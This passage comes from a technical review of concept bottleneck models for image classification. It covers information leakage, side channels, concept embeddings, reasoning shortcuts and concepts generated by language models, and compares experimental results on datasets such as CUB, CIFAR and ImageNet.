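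An incomplete concept set limits the accuracy of such a model. Havasi and colleagues point out that the encoder also limits the model, even when the set is complete, because it predicts each concept separately. Suppose the input shows that an animal has either fur or scales but not which, and the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5. About a quarter of the samples will then have both and another quarter neither. Their *autoregressive* encoder predicts the concepts one after another, basing each prediction on the concepts already sampled, so a sample with fur will rarely have scales as well.

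They tested these models on CUB with all 112 concepts. The concept column below gives the share of photographs on which the model got every concept right, a much stricter measure than average accuracy per concept.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
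| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model comes within a point of the best soft model. The joint model with $\lambda$ = 0.01 is nearly as good at identifying species, but it almost never gets all of a bird's attributes right.

The comparison slightly favors the hard models. Their label predictor had a hidden layer of 200 units, while the soft models had a single linear layer, so the hard models gained some of their accuracy by giving up weights that a person can read. They also trained for 150 passes through the data instead of 60, which probably explains why the hard model gets all the concepts right 20 points more often than the independent soft model. Its yes-or-no answers can't be the reason, because both models use the same concept loss. On a hospital task where both trained for 20 passes, they tied at 38.7%.

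Correcting concepts helped the hard models on both tasks but made the jointly trained soft models less accurate. But the autoregressive design is slow. By Havasi and colleagues' timings, it took about five times as long to train on CUB as a soft CBM. With 33,000 concepts, it would have to make 33,000 predictions in sequence. Makonnen and colleagues mention a later design, the stochastic CBM, that avoids the sequence by learning one joint distribution over all the concepts.

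Yes-or-no answers do not remove all hidden information. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that hard CBMs can still pass on unintended information through irrelevant concepts, as in the experiment with random concepts. Almudévar and colleagues also found that in autoregressive models, the values before rounding held about as much information about unlisted factors as in ordinary CBMs. That extra information no longer reaches the label predictor, but a user who reads "black wings: 0.99" still sees a number influenced by other features of the bird.

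### A side channel with an off switch

When the concept set is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel to the hard autoregressive model. The channel consists of unlabeled yes-or-no units, 100 for the bird task, which the model can use to encode any information that helps predict the species. The model then doesn't have to encode that information in the named concepts.

A small additional network estimates the unnamed units from the named ones. Putting these estimates in place of the real values switches the side channel off, because the output then depends on the photograph only through the named concepts. When Havasi and colleagues trained on part of the concept list, the model with its side channel on was about as accurate as a leaky joint CBM. With the side channel off, it did about as well as a hard model that never had one. Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of how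 complete the concept set is:

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}.$$

A score of 1 means the concepts hold everything the photograph reveals about the label. On CUB, the score reached 1 before the accuracy from true concepts peaked. The proposed explanation is that some attributes, such as belly colour, may help identify a species but be out of view in the photograph.

Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel might encode the label, leaving interventions with no effect. Havasi and colleagues found that interventions remained effective, though on CUB they helped less at first in models trained with only one or two groups of concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* cites their paper for the claim that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and intervenability, but their results are evidence against the loss of intervenability. Interventions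 probably still worked because the label predictor always received the true concepts alongside the unnamed units during training, so it learned to rely on correct concepts where they were informative.

### Penalizing extra information

The *minimal CBM* of Almudévar and colleagues leaves the concept values continuous and adds a penalty on $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, which ordinary training lacks. Because that quantity is hard to compute, they use a stand-in that grows with the squared distance between each unit's value and a target, which is 3 if the unit's concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every unit.

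The noise matters as much as the target. In the earlier example, the two black-winged species have log-odds of 2.2 and 4.6. The penalty, half the squared distance from 3, is 0.32 for species A and 1.28 for species B. The average of 0.80 is more than the 0.69 nats by which the leak can reduce the label loss. Moving the values to 2.9 and 3.1 would avoid most of the penalty, and without noise a label predictor could still separate them perfectly. With noise, the best possible cut-off is right only 54% of the time. In this example, a penalty weight $\gamma$ of 1 or more makes the penalty for any such leak at least as large as the reduction in label loss.

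Real models have many units, and their trade-off is more complicated. Almudévar and colleagues deliberately left some factors off the concept list and measured how much of the uncertainty about those factors the concept layer removed, beyond what the listed concepts already explained. MPI3D contains images of objects on a robot arm, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

| | CBM | Low $\gamma$ | Medium $\gamma$ | High $\gamma$ |
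|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, unlisted information | 28.1% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| MPI3D, label accuracy | 99.9% | 92.7% | 46.0% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10, unlisted information | 18.5% | 18.0% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, label accuracy | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB, unlisted information | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| CUB, label accuracy | 77.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |

The concepts listed for MPI3D contain little information about the object's shape, which is the label. An ordinary CBM still predicted the label correctly 99.9% of the time, but most of that accuracy disappeared when the leakage was blocked. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss should not count against the model, because it means predictions depend less on information outside the concepts. Concept accuracy hardly changed (from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB), and with low or medium $\gamma$ the minimal CBM responded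 better to interventions than the other designs, except on a set of animal photographs where all the designs did about equally well.

The penalty was much less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the highest setting removed less than one point out of 18.5, and on CUB the reduction was about as large as the measurement uncertainty. Almudévar and colleagues concede that removing all the extra information is still difficult on highly varied data, and they suggest success depends on how capable the backbone is. If so, larger backbones might help, but they did not test that. For future work, they propose an additional unit, which would be a side channel, to hold the useful information that the concepts miss.

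### A vector for every concept

Instead of restricting the concept layer, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, enlarged it. Their model represents each concept by a vector, a list of numbers. For concept $i$ it computes two vectors from the photograph, $\hat{c}_i^+$ for "present" and $\hat{c}_i^-$ for "absent". A scoring function reads the pair and outputs the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives the mixture

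$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, \hat{c}_i^+ + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, \hat{c}_i^-.$$

With 16 numbers in each vector, 22 concepts give the label predictor 352 inputs. To intervene, a person sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Training replaces each $\hat{p}_i$ with the true value a quarter of the time, so that the label predictor learns to respond to corrections.

Concept embedding models had their largest gain on a synthetic task with incomplete concepts, where they were 45 percentage points more accurate than CBMs with one number per concept. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, using six concepts and 256 classes, the embedding models were also 5 points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. Correcting their concept predictions usually improved accuracy too.

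Critics object that a vector of 16 numbers can hold much besides the concept. Almudévar and colleagues found that these vectors held more information about unlisted factors than an ordinary network with no concept layer did, both on MPI3D (43.2% against 35.0%) and on CIFAR-10 (27.2% against 19.8%). But on another synthetic dataset the vectors held far less than the ordinary network (15.8% against 45.5%), and on CUB there was hardly any difference.

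Some results that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues offer in favour of their design also look like evidence of leakage. In the model's vectors for "has white wings", birds of the same species lie close together, so the vectors encode more than wing colour. When the model was trained with 28 of the 112 CUB concepts, a linear model could predict the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign of rich, meaningful representations. Bird attributes tend to occur together, so the 28 concepts would account for part of that accuracy, but a critic could fairly attribute some of the rest to leakage. The model also tolerated a few wrong corrections better than ordinary CBMs did. They suggest this is because even the vector for the wrong answer carries information about the label.

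### The defence of benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga answered the critics in 2026. He uses "leakage" broadly, to include side channels as well as extra information in the named units. He argues that a strict bottleneck loses accuracy when its concept set is incomplete, as concept sets typically are in real data. Adding concepts doesn't reliably solve the problem, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Models with machine-generated concepts still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, and he takes this to mean that their lists are incomplete too. He concludes that an accurate model must let some information bypass the concepts, and he thinks few people would accept a severe loss of accuracy in return for interpretability.

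What matters, then, is where the extra information goes. Suppose that the representation of each concept has two parts, $\hat{C}_i = (\bar{C}_i, R_i)$. An intervention changes the concept part $\bar{C}_i$ and leaves the residual part $R_i$ alone. Write $R$ for all the residual parts together, and let the subscript $-i$ mean "all concepts except $i$". Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

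$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

$$\text{Localization:}\quad I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Sufficiency means that the residual parts hold all the information about the label that is in the photograph but not in the concepts. Localization means that the part a person can overwrite contributes what the true concept would. In the cancer example, signs that the tumour has spread could still influence the recommended treatment, and a doctor who corrected the tumour grade would no longer erase them.

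To obtain such a model, he adds a loss computed after setting every concept to its true value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_f\big(y \mid g(x \mid C := c)\big)\big].$$

Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the concept layer after the intervention, and the loss is low when the label predictor $f$ gives the right label a high probability. The link to sufficiency takes one line. If the intervention leaves the label predictor with the true concepts and the residual, the lowest loss it can reach is

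$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

The data fix $H(Y \mid C)$, so the encoder can lower the loss only by storing more useful information in $R$. This proof assumes localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that localization occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept value that is already correct is simpler than encoding the concept again elsewhere. As evidence, he trained a network on the added loss and the label loss without rewarding it for predicting concepts. The units he had overwritten with concept values during training came to predict those concepts with a mean ROC-AUC of 80.8% (where 50% is guessing), and the network responded to interventions.

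His main experiment uses an incomplete version of CUB with 22 concepts, drawn from 7 of the 28 attribute groups. The leaky model is a *hybrid CBM*, whose label predictor receives unnamed units (500 in this case) alongside the named concepts. He compared it with an independently trained CBM, which he treats as nearly leak-free. The hybrid classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, and the independent CBM 47.6%. They predicted the concepts almost equally well, with a mean ROC-AUC of 93.65% for the hybrid and 93.90% for the independent CBM. The hybrid also responded well to interventions. The new loss increased training time by about 10% when he added it to a concept embedding model.

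He then asked whether the hybrid uses the concepts in the same way as the leak-free model. Both label predictors are linear, so for each species he listed the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. Two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.31, while a hybrid trained without the added loss shared only 2.01 with the leak-free model. The agreement is striking because the hybrid has 522 units and the leak-free model has only 22. He asks why people who consider the leak-free model interpretable would not say the same of the hybrid.

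### Models that stopped responding

The added loss was necessary for this result. Without it, correcting concepts did not help several leaky models that Espinosa Zarlenga trained on the 22 concepts, including jointly trained CBMs, the hybrid with 500 unnamed units, and concept embedding models trained without random interventions. With all 112 concepts, corrections did help these models, though less than they helped the leak-free one. He recommends leakage for incomplete concept sets such as the 22, so a designer who permits it without adding the loss may get a model that corrections do not improve. In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had also found that interventions on hybrid models had little effect on accuracy.

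These failures don't refute his claim that leakage need not harm intervenability. The added loss restored intervenability in the models he tried, and similar trends appeared on four further tasks. One of those tasks, with 717 classes of scenes and only about 20 photographs per class, needed more than the loss. There he also switched off 75% of the unnamed units at random during training, to stop the models from memorizing photographs and to push the label predictor towards the concepts. In another task, which used 9 of 85 animal attributes, jointly trained CBMs without a side channel started out more accurate than the leak-free model but became less accurate as people corrected their concepts. These CBMs can hold leaked information only in the concepts, so the corrections overwrite it.

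Where the leak occurs therefore matters in practice. Successful designs either have separate unnamed units or use vectors that still carry information after an intervention. Most also train the label predictor on true concepts at least part of the time, as Havasi and colleagues' side-channel model already did in 2022.

### What the largest weights leave out

The comparison of top weights is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't show the unnamed units' combined share of a species' score. A unit's contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by its value. Named concepts have values between 0 and 1, so five concepts with weights of 2 can add at most 10. If 500 unnamed units each had a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1, they would add 50, and none would appear among the top five. Their total would be smaller if they had mixed signs, since they would largely cancel, but it could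 also be larger, since unnamed units can take values well above 1.

The hybrid classifies 73.3% of the photographs correctly and the leak-free model 47.6%, so at least 25.7% must be photographs that only the hybrid gets right. Since the two models predict the concepts about equally well, the unnamed units are probably why the hybrid gets most of these right. A list of the top five concepts would look as convincing for these photographs as for the rest.

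*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes a more direct test. It replaces the side channel's values with ones that don't depend on the input, for instance by averaging over the training data, and measures the share of predictions that stay the same. This share is called the Sidechannel Independence Score, and a model that decides by its concepts alone scores 100%. Leading designs trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the predictions made with the original and replaced values reduced this reliance and made interventions more effective.

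Debot and Marra also explain why a linear label predictor is no safeguard. If a single unnamed unit encodes the species, the linear layer shows how the model reaches its answer, because all the weight is on that unit, but the answer doesn't depend on the concepts. They therefore distinguish a readable function from readable inputs, and a model can have either without the other. A linear layer can even increase the use of the side channel. It cannot compute "exactly one of these two concepts is present", so if the label depends on that, the side channel has to supply the answer even though the concept set is complete.

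The defence's central claim, made by Espinosa Zarlenga, is that many interpretability objections are unfalsifiable because their proponents don't define interpretability in a measurable way. But the Sidechannel Independence Score is measurable, and a leaky model can fail it even when its concept accuracy, intervention curve and top weights all look good. He did not apply it to his hybrid, so we don't know what share of its decisions the 500 units determine.

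He also argues that even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions if its concept set is incomplete. That seems wrong for a strict bottleneck. Its concepts explain why the model predicted that the bird in a photograph is a woodpecker, even when the prediction is mistaken, though they may not explain why the bird is one. On the 22-concept task, the choice is between a complete account of a model that is right less than half the time and a partial account of one that is right almost three-quarters of the time. For many uses the partial account will be the better choice, as he says, provided that users know it is partial.

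### Corrections on unfamiliar photographs

Some of the strongest evidence against leakage comes from an earlier paper he co-wrote. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested interventions on inputs unlike the training data, such as bird photographs with random noise added. A person can often still recognize the wings in a noisy picture, so corrections should be especially valuable there.

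In ordinary CBMs, accuracy on the noisy photographs converged to the same level as on clean ones as people corrected more concepts. Each correction replaces the model's value with a fixed number, so once every concept is corrected, nothing from the noisy photograph reaches the label predictor. Concept embedding models stayed significantly less accurate on noisy photographs even after people had corrected all the concepts. A correction in these models selects between two vectors, and noise affects both because the network computes them from the photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*, and expect it wherever information from the input survives an intervention, including in residual side channels. The same surviving information lets leaky models remain accurate on familiar photographs when the concept set is incomplete.

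They conclude that there is a trade-off between making up for missing concepts and responding reliably to corrections on unfamiliar inputs. Their own design, MixCEM, is meant to reduce this trade-off. Each concept has a pair of fixed vectors that are the same for every photograph, plus a residual computed from the individual photograph. The model multiplies the residual by $1 - H(\hat{p}_i)$, where $H$ is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. At a probability of 0.99 about 92% of the residual remains, and at 0.5 none does. MixCEM was more accurate than strong competitors on both familiar and shifted inputs, with and without interventions. The method relies on the model becoming less certain when an input is unusual, as it did on their noisy bird photographs. A network that is confidently wrong about a concept would keep most of the residual.

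The 2026 defence includes leakage poisoning among the safety objections, then sets those objections aside, arguing that shortcuts, where a network relies on misleading correlations, are a general weakness of neural networks. That argument does not apply to leakage poisoning, because ordinary CBMs recovered fully on the same noisy photographs once people supplied the concepts.

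## How a model can be right with the wrong concepts

In a leaky model, the "black wings" unit still represents black wings, but its value also carries other information. A unit can also represent something entirely different from its named concept while the model still predicts the right labels, which researchers call a *reasoning shortcut*. Most of the theory comes from work on neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network predicts concepts and a fixed logical rule computes the label from them. Researchers usually train these models on labels alone, hoping the rule will force the concepts to match their names.

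Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a driving model with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian makes every decision correctly but gives a false reason for stopping. In an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the same network would drive on with people in the road because it reports them as red lights. Such false explanations can arise unintentionally, but *Birds look like cars* (2025) found that people can also deliberately manipulate the explanations of models that are interpretable by design.

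### Two concepts and one label

Suppose a model has two concepts, "black wings" and "red beak", and the label is 1 when a bird has exactly one of them. This rule is called exclusive or (XOR). The table shows two encoders that get every label right.

| True concepts | Label | Encoder that flips both | Encoder that merges pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
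| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The first encoder gets every concept wrong. Since the table already covers all four combinations, more photographs would not expose the error.

An encoder can assign an output pair to each of the four true pairs in $4^4 = 256$ ways. To keep the labels right, it must map each pair to one with the same label. Each label has two pairs, so $2^4 = 16$ maps do this, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If the encoder must compute each concept separately, using the wings alone for one and the beak alone for the other, only the correct map and the flip keep the labels right.

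Leakage scores would not detect the flip. If the four combinations are equally common, a flipped value carries exactly as much information about the label and the other concept as the true value does. The concept-task score would detect the encoder that merges pairs, because its second unit has become a copy of the label. Shortcuts and leakage therefore overlap, but a model can have a severe shortcut without any leakage.

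Interventions can also mislead. For example, the flipped encoder encodes a bird with black wings and no red beak as 0, 1 instead of 1, 0. If a birdwatcher corrects only the wings, the pair becomes 1, 1 and the model switches to the wrong label. Correcting both concepts restores the right label, so a test that replaces all concepts at once would show 100% accuracy before and after. Comparing the predicted concepts with the true ones reveals the flip, but that requires concept labels.

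### When the labels determine the concepts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, generalized this kind of counting. Write $g$ for the true concepts of an input, $\alpha(g)$ for the concepts that the encoder outputs, and $\beta$ for the rule that computes the label. The number of deterministic maps with perfect labels is

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\},$$

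where $\mathcal{A}$ contains the maps that the architecture can learn, and the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The theorem assumes that the input settles the concepts and that the concepts settle the label. If the count is 1, only the correct map fits. If it is higher, the labels cannot tell the correct map from the others, however many examples of the same kind the model sees. Encoders can also hedge between several maps. But under the same assumptions, for models that apply the rule with probabilities, any hedged solution with perfect labels is a mixture of the deterministic ones, so removing the deterministic shortcuts removes those too.

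The formula has few moving parts: the rule, the combinations in the data and the set of learnable maps, which the architecture and any extra training terms can shrink. For the XOR task it gives these counts:

| Added to label training | Maps left, concepts computed together | Maps left, concepts computed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 2 |
| Concept labels for one of the four combinations | 8 | 1 |
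| Concept labels for all four | 1 | 1 |
| A second task: are both concepts present? | 4 | 1 |
| A penalty for failing to reconstruct the input | 4 | 2 |

When the encoder computes the concepts together, a concept label fixes its output only for the labelled combination, so ruling out every shortcut takes labels for all four combinations. When it computes each concept separately, one labelled combination is enough. Requiring the model to reconstruct its input rules out encoders that merge different inputs, but not the flip, which loses no information. A second task helps only if it separates concepts that the first one confuses. In a digit-addition problem from the overview by Marconato and colleagues, also predicting whether the first digit is larger rules out one shortcut but leaves another.

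A standard CBM also learns its label predictor, so the concept predictor and the label predictor can both be wrong in ways that cancel out. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call this a joint reasoning shortcut in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They study models trained without concept labels, whose units have no names until someone matches them to concepts after training. They therefore accept concepts that are only reordered or negated, as long as the label predictor undoes the change. By that standard the XOR flip is harmless, but it is an error if the unit already has the name "black wings".

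Their identifiability theorem states that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended concepts and the intended rule, apart from those harmless changes. Besides the two assumptions above, the theorem requires that the label predictor get no benefit from spreading probability over concept combinations with different labels. CBMs in general don't meet this third requirement, but most of the architectures in their experiments do.

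Few tasks are likely to meet the theorem's main condition. Bortolotti and colleagues counted shortcuts for a task in which the model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. In a small version with only a few different digits, there were dozens of shortcuts when the rule was fixed and about a hundred thousand when the model had to learn it. In the largest version they counted, there were hundreds of thousands with a fixed rule and more than $10^{20}$ with a learned one. Most of the difference between fixed and learned rules comes from label predictors that differ only on concept values the encoder never outputs. Without those duplicates, a learned rule had about twice as many shortcuts as a fixed one in the small version and more than ten times as many in the largest.

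### How often models learn shortcuts

The existence of a shortcut doesn't mean that training will find it. Marconato and colleagues tested this with three neuro-symbolic methods, DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which apply the rule in different ways. For each method they trained models until 30 fitted the labels almost perfectly. On a three-concept version of XOR, where the label is 1 if an odd number of concepts are present, every model had learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% had. The training data covered every combination of concepts in both tasks. With separate computation, the share fell to zero for all three methods on both tasks. (Flipping three concepts changes whether their number is odd, so the flip that survives with two concepts fails with three.)

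Separate computation did not ensure correct concepts when the training data left out some combinations. In another addition task, the training set had only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A model can then swap even digits for odd ones and still get every sum right. F1 scores, which account for both missed and false detections, ranged from 85 to 99 out of 100 for labels but were close to zero for concepts. The table gives the concept scores after various remedies, including an entropy term that rewards a model for spreading its predictions over all the digits.

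| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Both, plus reconstruction | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy worked for any method, and Semantic Loss stayed below 50 on every combination in the table. Training on two tasks worked better. On a small set of digit pairs, models that learned only to add had concept scores of zero, and models that learned only to multiply scored between 38 and 78. Models that learned both scored at least 98.

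Marconato and colleagues also used real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. The model still merged many different situations into one for left turns, because the annotations were poor. In a large set of images, the concepts needed for a left turn were labeled absent, and the models learned to predict them as absent.

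Bortolotti and colleagues trained CBMs without concept labels, using separate computation throughout. Before scoring the concepts, they matched the units to the true concepts as well as possible, so the order of the units could not lower the score. They scored the learned rule by giving the label predictor the true concepts. The third task below uses pictures of simple 3D objects, sorted into three classes by a logical formula.

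| Task | Label score | Concept score | Rule score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Is the sum odd? | 90 | 9 | 54 |
| Classes of 3D scenes | 99 | 19 | 1 |

The sum task has no shortcuts when the model reads each digit separately. The CBM recovered both the concepts and the rule in that setting, as the theorem predicts, but it recovered neither on the other tasks. It often merged several digits into one value, probably because the odd-sum task only requires telling odd digits from even ones. DeepProbLog was given the correct rule in advance, but it still scored only 43 on the concepts of the odd-sum task, compared with 99 on the labels.

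One experiment separates what concept labels do for the encoder from what they do for the label predictor. Bortolotti and colleagues removed all pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second from the odd-sum training data. A model can fit the remaining pairs by reducing each digit to 0 (even) or 1 (odd) and subtracting the second from the first. On the missing pairs this gives −1, which is not a valid answer. Without concept labels, the CBM scored 99 on familiar pairs and 1 on the missing ones. With full concept labels, its score on the missing pairs rose only to 40, because the label predictor could still learn the wrong rule. That score reached 97 when the label predictor was also trained on true concepts paired with their task labels.

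### What this means for longer concept lists

Full concept labels prevent the crudest shortcuts. The bird CBM of Koh and colleagues predicted about 97% of its attributes correctly, so it can't have swapped the meanings of many of them on familiar species. But the labels constrain the model only on the combinations of attributes they cover. The 112 attributes allow about $5 \times 10^{33}$ combinations, and the training data contain at most 200, one for each species. If an encoder only identifies the species and outputs that species' attributes, training doesn't determine what it would output for a bird with an unfamiliar combination.

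That is a worst case, since the count assumes that every map is equally easy to learn. Separate computation would let labels carry over to new combinations, as in the XOR table, but it is hard to apply to photographs. It suits inputs made of independent objects, such as two digits. In a driving scene, someone first has to isolate the objects, and Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that automatic tools for this can introduce their own errors.

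When a model uses thousands of concepts, their labels will usually be incomplete, noisy or machine-generated. If a concept has no labels, only the training signal from the output connects it to its name, as in the experiments above. A network can also learn wrong labels perfectly. If an annotator consistently marks pedestrians as red lights, the concept loss rewards the network for making the same mistake, and its concept accuracy will be high when measured against that annotator's labels. The overview cites evidence that large pretrained models can misidentify even basic visual concepts.

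Labelling only a few examples of each concept may partly solve the problem. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) ties each concept to the average representation of a few labelled examples, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that one labelled image per digit can be enough to choose between concept assignments that fit the task labels equally well. According to the overview, a few labelled examples can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full concept labels do, if the examples of each concept form a distinct cluster in the network's representation. This approach prevented all shortcuts on digits and simple scenes but not on the driving task.

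Without concept labels, researchers can train several models and compare the concepts they learn. If one model flips the two XOR concepts and another does not, the task labels do not determine those concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the models may have learned the same shortcut. According to the overview, five to ten models are enough in practice. Training that many is practical for digit classifiers but much less so for a language model with billions of parameters.

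Scale could also help models learn the right concepts. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining on huge collections of captioned images to work partly like concept labels and partly like training on many tasks at once, because matching images to so many captions probably requires a network to represent colours and shapes separately. They leave open whether large pretrained models have reasoning shortcuts, because the existing theory covers only models with a separate concept layer and label rule.

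## Machine-generated concepts and accuracy on large image datasets

Labelling concepts by hand becomes impractical well before a dataset reaches the size normally used to train image classifiers. For CUB, crowd workers judged 312 attributes on every photograph, making about 3.7 million judgements. ImageNet, the usual benchmark for large classifiers, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The first CBM built for it has 4,505 concepts, so checking each one on every photograph would take almost 6 billion judgements.

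Hand labels are expensive, and they can also be unreliable. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that a single worker labelled each CUB photograph. CBMs usually train on the majority labels for each species, which match the workers' labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, partly because legs, wings or tails are often out of view.

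Since 2022, researchers have mostly used pretrained models to build concept bottleneck models. A language model proposes the concepts, an image-text model scores each image against them, and a sparse linear layer (one whose weights are mostly zero) predicts the class from the scores.

### Borrowing concepts from other data

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, started from a finished network. They freeze the backbone and look for each concept in its features, the list of numbers it computes for an image. To find "stripes", they take 50 pairs of pictures with and without stripes, usually from a different dataset, and fit a flat boundary between the two groups of features. The vector $c_i$ perpendicular to that boundary represents the concept. The score of a new image $x$ with features $f(x)$ is then

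$$\frac{\langle f(x), c_i\rangle}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2},$$

which measures how far the features point in the direction of stripes.

If the backbone is CLIP's image network, even the example pictures are unnecessary. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained on captioned images to map both into the same space, so the text network's vector for the word "stripes" can serve as $c_i$.

Borrowed concepts may leave out much of the information needed for a task. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the original network was 70.1% accurate. A post-hoc CBM with 170 borrowed concepts reached 52.0%, and one with CLIP text concepts reached 60.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid. After fixing the concept part, they train a second linear predictor directly on the backbone's features and add its output to that of the first. This residual raised the two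 models' accuracy to 68.0% and 69.1%, respectively. It is a side channel, but a user can remove it to see what the concepts predict alone.

### Letting a language model write the list

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated the whole process and built the first CBM for ImageNet. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. GPT-3 lists the most important features for recognizing each class, the things commonly seen around it and its broader categories.
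2. Filters delete concepts longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, concepts too similar to a class name and concepts that CLIP barely detects in the training images.
3. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining concept.
4. A linear concept layer learns to reproduce these scores from the backbone's features. Concepts that it reproduces badly are dropped.
5. A sparse linear layer learns to predict the class, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

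In step 4, let $q_i$ be the values of unit $i$ across the training images and $P_i$ CLIP's scores for concept $i$ on the same images, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximizes

$$\frac{q_i^3 \cdot P_i^3}{\lVert q_i^3\rVert\,\lVert P_i^3\rVert},$$

where the cubes apply to each entry. Cubing gives most of the influence to images with extreme scores, so the unit has to agree with CLIP mainly on the clearest cases. Because CLIP only supplies training targets, the method works with any backbone. But "label-free" only means free of human labels, and the units inherit CLIP's mistakes.

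*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) presents LaBo, a system that uses CLIP's scores directly. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a smaller language model splits them into short phrases. A selection rule then picks the same number of phrases for every class, favouring phrases that match few other classes and that together cover the range of candidates. A linear layer weights CLIP's scores for the selected phrases. Across 11 datasets, LaBo averaged 85.7% accuracy with all the training data, against 87.4% for a linear classifier on the same CLIP features. With one labelled image per class, LaBo was more accurate, at 63.4% against 51.7%, probably because GPT-3's descriptions supply knowledge that one image cannot.

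### The accuracy cost, then and now

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces M-CBM, one of the stronger recent designs. M-CBM extracts concepts from the backbone instead of asking a language model which ones might matter. It does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct the backbone's features from many units, only a few of which are active at once. GPT-4.1 compares images that activate a unit with images that don't, and proposes a name for the concept. Because that name is only a hypothesis, GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images for the concept, and a new concept layer is trained on those labels. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for ImageNet's 2,648 concepts.

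The table compares each model with the same backbone without a concept layer. The M-CBM figures are for a very sparse version, in which about five concepts account for nearly all of each class score.

| Model | Dataset | Concepts | Residual | With concept layer | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, 2022 | CUB | 112 | No | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| Post-hoc CBM, 2022 | CUB | 112 | Yes | 61.0% | 61.2% |
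| Label-free CBM, 2023 | CUB | 211 | No | 74.3% | 76.7% |
| M-CBM, 2026 | CUB | 278 | No | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| Label-free CBM, 2023 | ImageNet | 4,505 | No | 72.0% | 76.1% |
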